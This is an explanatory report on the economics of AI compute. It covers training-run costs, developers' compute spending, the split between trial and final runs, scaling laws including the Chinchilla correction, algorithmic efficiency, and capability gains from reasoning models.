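Compute is growing by a factor of 5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49, so the cost of the largest runs should grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year. Epoch AI estimates a factor of 3.5.

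Such close agreement is partly luck, because the figures cover different things. The compute trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023. The price-performance figure is an average over all AI chips sold, including those used to serve customers, and is based on their theoretical top speed. A training run also needs servers, networking and electricity, and it often uses chips that the developer bought a year or more earlier. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute also count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, while its price-performance measure gives the 8-bit operation half the weight.

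The cost of a training run also depends on what is counted. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the run cost $40 million in electricity and hardware value lost during training. They assumed that chips lose about 28% of their value in a year as better ones appear, so a run lasting a few months uses up only a small part of the purchase price. The higher figure is a better guide to who can afford to enter the field, and the lower one to what a company gives up by training one more model. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as those based on electricity and lost hardware value.

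Cottier and colleagues estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million to train, less than GPT-4, though Epoch AI estimates that it used more than twice the compute. This is in large part because Google makes its own chips. They valued a TPU v4 at about $5,200, compared with about $12,100 for an equivalent Nvidia chip. The TPU value is a guess that averages a manufacturing cost and a market price, so the $30 million is less certain than the figure for GPT-4.

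Neither estimate includes the cost of staff or of experiments before the final run. For four models studied in more detail, including these two, pay for researchers and engineers, counting company shares, made up 29 to 49% of the full development cost. Energy made up only 2 to 6%.

The most expensive run with a published estimate is Grok 4's, at $490 million, or about $2 per H100-hour. A new H100 cost $28,000 in 2024, or about $56,000 with servers and networking, and by Cottier and colleagues' method this equipment loses about $2.10 of its value every hour. Because the hourly costs are so close, the estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are roughly comparable.

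In the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, training compute grew about 24-fold and its cost grew about 12-fold. The cost per operation halved, so price-performance between the two runs improved about 1.3-fold a year, slightly less than for chips in general. At Grok 4's cost per operation, AlexNet's entire training would cost about 46 cents.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023 (90% range 2.0 to 2.9), or about threefold excluding models trained on Google's chips. They expected the most expensive publicly announced run to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had expected a run to cost nearly that much in 2024. The highest known cost has grown more slowly than either forecast implied. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, in which the most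 expensive run cost about ten times as much as GPT-4. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have made it about 18 times.

### What companies spend on compute

Companies' total spending on compute is better documented than the cost of their training runs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified about the company's computing costs in May 2026, in its court case against Elon Musk. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026), he put them at roughly $30 million in 2017 and expected them to reach $50 billion in 2026. That is a 1,700-fold increase in nine years, or about 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that $50 billion is roughly three times what OpenAI spent in 2025, so growth has been faster lately.

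OpenAI has also disclosed how much electrical power its computers can draw, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into growth from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents in two years, or about fourfold a year. The cost formula gives a similar result, since capacity would grow 4.2 to 4.5 times a year if spending tripled each year and a dollar bought 1.4 to 1.5 times as much performance as the year before. OpenAI rents nearly all of this hardware from cloud companies, so its spending also covers their costs and profits.

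Anthropic's spending on compute started from a smaller base than OpenAI's and has grown faster. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending has grown by a factor of 4 each year, compared with 3 for OpenAI's.

Anthropic's own accounts support the latest figure. The prospectus for its public share sale lists compute costs of $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports from an amended filing that these costs were $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Together the two filings imply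 costs of about $9.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, nearly five times as much as a year earlier.

These totals are far larger than the cost of any known training run. OpenAI's planned spending for 2026 would pay for about 100 runs the size of Grok 4's. Some of the difference is the cost of serving customers, but at Anthropic that accounted for at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion in those six months on training, research and its own use of its models, enough for 12 Grok 4 runs.

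## Trial runs and final training runs

The published trend counts final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, but developers spend most of their research and development (R&D) compute on other work. To prepare for a final run, they train many other models to learn what works and use existing models to generate training data. OpenAI's 2018 analysis counted the trials in neural architecture search, but estimates for today's language models normally exclude such trials.

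### What trial runs are for

Before training a large model, a developer has to make many choices, such as how strongly to adjust the parameters after each batch, how to arrange the layers, and how much computer code to mix into the text. Theory settles few of these choices, so developers train small models that differ in a single choice and compare the results. They also train series of models of increasing size and fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute. Before an expensive final run, they often do a smaller trial run to catch software faults. Some runs fail, and companies never release some of the models they finish.

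The most detailed public record of this work covers Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found that trials took 82% of the project's 8.3 million hours of chip time. The share was lowest in pre-training, at 68.5%, because the final runs were so large. It was above 91% in every later stage because the team tried many recipes and the final runs were fairly short.

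These totals leave out another 4.9 million chip-hours on the Frontier supercomputer, which the team used to generate training examples and remove problems that the model already solved too often to learn from. Frontier's AMD chips differ too much from the Nvidia chips used for training to simply add the hours together.

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier project by the same group, in which trials took only about half of the compute. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to having more training stages. Pre-training alone needs one round of trials, while Olmo 3 needed at least six.

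### Choosing a large design from small runs

Suppose a developer plans a final run of 10^25 FLOP and must choose between two designs, A and B. It trains each at three small sizes and measures the part of the error that further training could remove. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Error of design A | Error of design B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 10^21 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
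| 10^22 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 10^25 (predicted) | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Design A has a lower error than design B in all three trials, but A's error falls by 10% with each tenfold increase in compute, while B's falls by 15%. If both trends continue, B's error drops below A's between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP and is about 10% lower at the scale of the final run. The six small runs together use 0.2% as much compute as the final run.

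The prediction extrapolates far beyond a short trend. If B's error actually fell by 12% with each tenfold increase, the two designs would have the same error at full size. A careful developer might therefore also train both at 10^24 FLOP, which together would take 20% as much compute as the final run. Five such comparisons would use as much compute as the final run, so a few trials near full size can easily use more than hundreds of small ones.

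The problem also arises with real designs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that some inventions, including the transformer, save more compute at larger scales. Small trials can understate how useful such inventions are.

### How much goes to final runs

Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares estimates for OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

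| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI's total comes from press reports about documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research spending in 2024. It added this to the training figure because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguished training from research. Assuming three years would raise the R&D total to $6 billion and lower the share of final runs to 8%.

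The cost of OpenAI's final runs is also an estimate, and GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of it. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges give a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion would be only about a quarter of the R&D total, so the conclusion that most R&D compute went to other work is much safer than the 10% figure.

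MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. To estimate the cost of each company's final training runs, Denain and Wu converted the training compute of its published models into chip-hours at a plausible utilisation, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For reinforcement learning, they give a utilisation of 5 to 20% in the text but 1 to 10% in the appendix. The appendix's range would raise the estimated cost.

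MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo, its video generator, whose training compute is especially uncertain. Without Hailuo's final runs the share falls to about 12%, which is too low because the R&D total still includes Hailuo's trials. Z.ai's share is probably too high, since its filing reports what it paid outside providers for compute and omits the cost of its own hardware.

Morrison and colleagues counted the chip-hours used in a single project, Olmo 3, so their count is a useful check on costs inferred from company accounts. Final runs took 18% of the compute, within the range for the three companies. The only evidence for leading American developers is still one estimate for one company in 2024.

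### Accounting windows and unreleased models

Companies pay for training months before they release a model, so Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the models it released in a period starting and ending one quarter later. The length of that delay matters when budgets grow quickly. If spending triples every year, moving the spending period by three months changes the total by about a third.

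OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it from about May to September 2024. If Epoch AI had counted only models released by December 2024, it would have left out this one model and so missed most of OpenAI's spending on final training runs that year.

Unreleased models also lower the share of final runs. If OpenAI had spent $300 million training another model in 2024 and then shelved it, the cost would count as exploration. Releasing the same model would raise the share from about 10% to 16%, although the computation would be the same. Denain and Wu leave out models that companies sold to customers without a public release. They doubt that this matters much, because these were probably released models with a little extra training.

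Failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs tend to make trials use chips less efficiently, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. If final runs achieved twice the utilisation of other R&D work and received 10% of the spending, they would account for about 18% of the operations.

### When final runs stop growing

A developer can expand its research even if its largest final run doesn't grow. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster who looked only at the two final runs would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was cutting back on compute.

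A company that spends 10% of its R&D compute on final runs could raise that to 50% and train a model with five times the compute, without buying more chips. At the trend of fivefold growth a year, that would equal a year's progress. The company could do this only once, and it would give up nearly half of its other R&D work. Still, because this is possible, a few record-setting runs are weak evidence of how much compute is available.

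### The cost of copying a result

Developers that follow a leader can skip many of the trials the leader needed. They may hire its researchers, read its papers, or learn that an approach works and concentrate on it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek-R1 used an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative figure for o1.

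Followers can also train their models on a leading model's answers, a method often called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that these could contain 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to a smaller model. The smaller model's size still limits what it can learn. On AIME, an American mathematics contest, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 72.6%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9%.

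Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Companies that follow the leaders still need to run many trials of their own. If copying replaced most experiments, MiniMax and Z.ai should spend a much larger share on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax's share is about twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is similar to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to support a firm conclusion.

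The cost of reaching a result first therefore differs from the cost of repeating it. A forecast of when the first company will build a system has to account for failed attempts. The cost of the final run is a better guide to how soon others will follow, though it leaves out their own trial runs.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

If researchers must test ideas in large experiments, the supply of compute may limit how fast AI research progresses. Adding people, or AI systems that do the same work, would then help only a little. But better researchers might choose experiments more carefully and learn as much from fewer of them.

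Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which shows how easily one input can replace another. Compute and researchers are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When they are complements, a shortage of either holds back the whole research effort. If a laboratory where both inputs matter equally gets 100 times as many researchers with the same compute, the standard formula implies that its effective research effort grows 30-fold at an elasticity of 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, it grows only 1.98-fold, and no number of researchers could more than double it.

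Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

They then measured compute by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. This assumes that useful experiments must grow along with those models. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace such experiments at all.

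The two results differ because the price of an operation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. For example, if wages double, if an operation becomes ten times cheaper, and if the largest models need 1,000 times as many operations, a full-size experiment costs 100 times as much as before. Companies in the data shifted their spending from wages towards compute. If the relevant input is operations, they bought more of something that had become cheaper, as they would with a substitute. If the relevant input is full-size experiments, they spent a growing share on something whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests that they could not do without it.

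The bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second model goes away only if developers can keep learning from trials of a fixed size, or from trials that shrink relative to the final run. If trials at a thousandth of full size were always reliable, a developer could run 1,000 of them for the compute of one full-size run, but the bottleneck would remain because the trials would still have to grow in step with the largest AI models.

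The data are not enough to settle this question. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio based on OpenAI's reported spending in 2024. The number of full-size experiments a company could run is therefore constant in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. In the Olmo projects, compute for trials rose from about equal to that for final runs to 4.6 times as much, which suggests that the ratio does change.

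The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. It fell to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, with a margin of error that included 1.

Whitfill and Wu also contributed to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. It argues that the best test would be for a company to give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, but that this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI systems doing AI research, also leaves the question open because it deliberately excludes any bottleneck from experiments.

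AI systems that do research also need compute, so they compete with experiments for chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on its actual size.

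### The division of compute in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027, assumes that experiments become the main bottleneck. Its supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), sets out how a leading company might divide its compute. Dean called this part a best guess rather than an informed forecast. Even the figures for 2024 are estimates, based on OpenAI.

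| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The company's total compute also grows 60-fold in this forecast, so the compute used for experiments grows from the equivalent of 10,000 H100s to more than 5 million. AI researchers get only 6% of the compute because Dean expects that running more of them would leave too little to test their ideas. If researchers could replace experiments as easily as Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate implies, a company would have good reason to run many more AI researchers.

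Dean's forecast of total compute has been more accurate than his forecast of how it would be divided. He expected the leading company to use the equivalent of 1 million H100s on average in 2025, and Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI rise from about 390,000 at the start of that year to 1.7 million at the end. He expected 30% to go to serving customers, but Epoch AI puts OpenAI's actual share at roughly half. His 4% figure for experiments in 2024 also looks low. He assigned about 60% of R&D compute to training runs, while Epoch AI traced about 10% of R&D spending to the final runs of released models. Part of that gap arises because Dean's training runs include attempts at new models that OpenAI may never have released.

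## How more compute becomes more capability

Companies pay for larger training runs partly because they can forecast unusually well how much added compute will reduce a language model's error at predicting text. The error falls along a smooth curve, which developers can estimate in advance from small runs. Forecasting what the model will then be able to do is much harder. Since late 2024, much of the improvement in leading models has also come from methods that these curves don't cover.

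### The first scaling laws for language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of 1.95, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

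Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss followed power laws, in which multiplying an input by a fixed factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. For a model of the best size for its compute, with plenty of data:

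loss = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on how the text is divided into tokens. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and 100 times lowers it by 21%. Models of the same size had nearly the same loss whether they were deep and narrow or shallow and wide. The formula cannot hold forever because it would eventually bring the loss close to zero, and no model can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten at some point but saw no sign of it in their data.

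"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended that a developer with ten times the compute train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers built models this way for two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

### The correction of 2022

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and gave different advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. In one of their three methods, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets. Each budget had a best model size, because smaller models could not make use of all the text and larger ones were trained on too little of it. The best size grew at the same rate as the best amount of text, so a developer with ten times the compute should increase both about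 3.2-fold.

To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large majority of tests, and it also took less compute to run because it was smaller.

Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons for Kaplan and colleagues' earlier result. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model as a run goes on, which lowers the loss towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their runs, so a loss measured partway through was higher than it would have been in a run planned to stop there. Most of their models were also very small. Later researchers found that the result also arose because Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the parameters that convert tokens into numbers.

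Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their data in a formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an ideal model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give:

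1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training with ten times the parameters and ten times the text takes 100 times the compute. It lowers the last two terms to 0.038 and 0.086 and the loss to 1.81, halving the reducible part of the loss, which is everything above E. The larger run would take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra.

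These constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors across runs instead of summing them, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error in the published version. The table repeats the example with both sets of constants.

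| | Published: Chinchilla | Published: 100 times the compute | Corrected: Chinchilla | Corrected: 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Loss from limited parameters | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Loss from limited training | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The correction matters most for deciding how to divide compute between model size and training data. With the published constants, the formula attributes twice as much of Chinchilla's loss to limited data as to limited size, so it recommends training on far more text, about 70 tokens per parameter. With the corrected constants, the two terms are nearly equal and the best ratio is about 20, which Chinchilla used and the other two methods had suggested. The main advice from 2022 therefore still holds, although the published formula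 most often quoted for it did not support it.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter also doesn't hold in every case. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which better text needed fewer tokens per parameter. Developers who expect many customers have a reason to train a smaller model for longer, because each answer costs less to produce. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter.

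Researchers don't agree on why the loss follows a power law. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) reviews several explanations. In one, a model learns many small pieces of knowledge in order of how often they are useful, and those frequencies follow a power law. But other researchers found power-law scaling on artificial data without that pattern. Without an agreed theory, the main reason to trust an extrapolation is that earlier ones have been accurate.

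### Why a predictable loss does not give predictable skills

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens have nothing to do with any given skill, so a model could learn to do long division reliably with hardly any change in its average loss. In the example above, the typical probability of the right token rises only from about one in seven to one in six, and those numbers don't show which new problems the larger model can solve.

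Scores on benchmarks, or standard tests, rise with compute along an S-shaped curve. They stay near the bottom while the test is too hard, climb steeply, and level off when it becomes too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses such a curve to relate a model's benchmark score to its general capability.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by seven. The numbers in this example are invented.

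| Compute, compared with the first model | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 87.5% |

The odds improve at a steady rate, but on a test of 100 questions, the first model would usually get none right and the second about two, which could easily be luck. Someone with only those two results could not tell whether a score of 50% was two more tenfold increases away or five. Ho and colleagues had this problem with their hardest tests. Few models had scored well on the newest ones, so the researchers thought their method probably overestimated how difficult those tests were.

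Researchers have long disputed whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Some point to tasks on which small models score almost nothing and larger ones do well. Others reply that the jump comes from the way the task is scored, which can make steady improvement look sudden. If a problem takes 20 steps and only a fully correct solution counts, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 1% of the problems. At 90% per step it solves 12%, and at 99% it solves 82%.

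The reply explains many apparent jumps well, and it suggests tracking a finer measure, such as accuracy per step. It is less helpful for predicting when a model will complete the whole task. Forecasters still have to guess how many steps the task takes and how accurate the model must be at each, so even a jump that is an artefact of scoring can surprise them.

Test scores are easier to predict from compute within the range that models have already reached. Epoch AI's method of estimating training compute from test scores relies on this, but it works only among models of similar efficiency, since more efficient models score higher with the same compute.

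### Algorithmic efficiency

Gains in algorithmic efficiency are usually measured by how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method matches an older method's score with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled.

In the best-known early estimate, Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 15 months, faster than Moore's law, which would have given an 11-fold improvement. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency had risen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill later argued that correcting for a bias in the data could reduce that figure roughly tenfold. The models with the best methods also tended to have the most compute, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

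In 2025, Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods by using families of models that share the same methods and differ only in scale. They measured how much capability rose with compute within Meta's Llama families, subtracted this effect from the progress of leading models, and attributed the rest to better methods. On their capability scale, better methods added 0.297 units a year, while multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 units. Matching a year of better methods with compute alone would therefore take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

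The estimate of 6 times a year is very uncertain. The first two Llama families gave estimates of 5 and 4 times a year, but Llama 3.1 gave 20, and the researchers could not explain why. Their full range runs from no improvement to 50 times a year. Epoch AI's calculation of the best length for a training run assumed 3 times a year, which is within this range.

In such a calculation, anything that raises scores without adding to estimated training compute counts as efficiency. That includes better data and longer reasoning at the time of use, which people would not usually call better training algorithms.

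### Efficiency gains that appear only at large scale

Using a single yearly rate also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by replacing components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes since 2017 had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the transformer itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

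In small models, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain, far short of the 22,000-fold gain, even with generous allowances for advances they did not test. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the main design for language before transformers, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

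Their curves give a total gain of 3,360-fold when extended to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model of 2023. The change from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the change from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's contributes a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a developer who still used 10^16 FLOP, all the progress in methods might have given only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

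Cunningham and colleagues consider it conclusive that progress has favoured large scales. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is much less certain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the curves extend to about a million times the compute at which the fit starts. The result is sensitive to how steeply the LSTM's loss falls, and researchers have tuned LSTMs at scale far less than transformers. The experiments also leave out data improvements and methods newer than 2023.

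Forecasters often multiply growth in compute by growth in efficiency to get growth in what they call effective compute. If compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold. This describes the past progress of companies that kept expanding their training runs reasonably well. It becomes misleading when a forecaster changes one rate but not the other, because some of the efficiency gain happened only because compute was growing.

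Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme alternative. The usual formula is capability = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. They replace it with:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

A developer with A = 100 and T = 10, in arbitrary units, has a capability of 10 × 10 = 100. If its researchers make the algorithms ten times better, its capability stays the same, since T is still the smaller number. If it then buys ten times as much compute, capability rises to 100 × 100 = 10,000. Under the usual formula, each step would have raised capability tenfold. Real progress is probably somewhere between the two formulas, so a slowdown in compute would also slow measured efficiency, by an unknown amount.

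Measured efficiency gains also depend on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but is always twice that of an ordinary transformer. Measured progress over the methods of 2012 therefore does not show that anyone is still improving on today's methods.

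Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scales because companies were expanding their runs, which made such methods the most useful to them. In that case, researchers might find more methods that work at a fixed scale if compute became scarce and runs stopped growing.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI's o1, introduced in September 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model. Such models need extra compute for reinforcement learning and for the long reasoning they write out before answering. The extra training is a one-time expense for the developer, but the longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer.

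A model with 70 billion parameters, using two operations per parameter for each token, needs 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to generate an answer of 1,000 tokens and 15 times as much for one of 15,000. The compute used to train Chinchilla is enough to generate about 4.2 billion of the short answers or 280 million of the long ones. A popular service could generate that many, so it matters a great deal whether a forecast counts the compute used to train models or the compute used to run them.

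Epoch AI estimated how much additional pre-training would have produced the same gains as the new methods. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for earlier GPT models, then used the curve to calculate how much compute GPT-4o, the probable basis of o1, would have needed to match o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute as it had used, though o1 had probably used less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. Across several models and tests, the central estimate was a factor of about 10, with a range from 1 to 100.

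A comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that reasoning training and longer reasoning contributed about equally to the newer model's improvement. The newer model can answer with or without extended reasoning, and turning it on made the output 10 to 20 times longer. The comparison assumes that the newer model is essentially the older one with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

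The gains from reasoning vary widely by task. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models were little better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. The largest gains came in mathematics, where a program can check answers and reward correct ones. Most benchmarks use questions with clear answers, so they probably overstate how much reasoning helps with ordinary work.

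### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor measure of changes in capability over time because leading models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks using a method from Ho and colleagues. It estimates each model's capability, along with each benchmark's difficulty and steepness (how sharply scores rise with capability), by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. Two models can then be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, provided other models' scores connect the benchmarks used. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

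According to Epoch AI, the highest capability score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Epoch AI fits a single growth rate of fivefold a year to the training compute of the largest language models since 2020. Capability by this measure therefore began to improve faster without a corresponding change in the fitted compute trend.

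| Model | Release | Type | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Non-reasoning | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | Non-reasoning | 126.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Non-reasoning | 137.6 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Reasoning | 136.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Reasoning | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Reasoning | 162.5 |

The difference between 14 and 6 points a year is partly due to timing. The non-reasoning series runs from March 2023 to February 2025. Its record barely moved in the first year and rose by 11 points in the second, almost as fast as for reasoning models. When Epoch AI split the record by date instead of by type of model, it found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024, five months before o1 was released, and about 15 points a year after.

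Ho and colleagues also found that progress sped up in April 2024, to 1.95 times its earlier rate. But when they tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Better evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compares eight kinds of curve by how well they predict later results. On three of four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a set of programming tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming.

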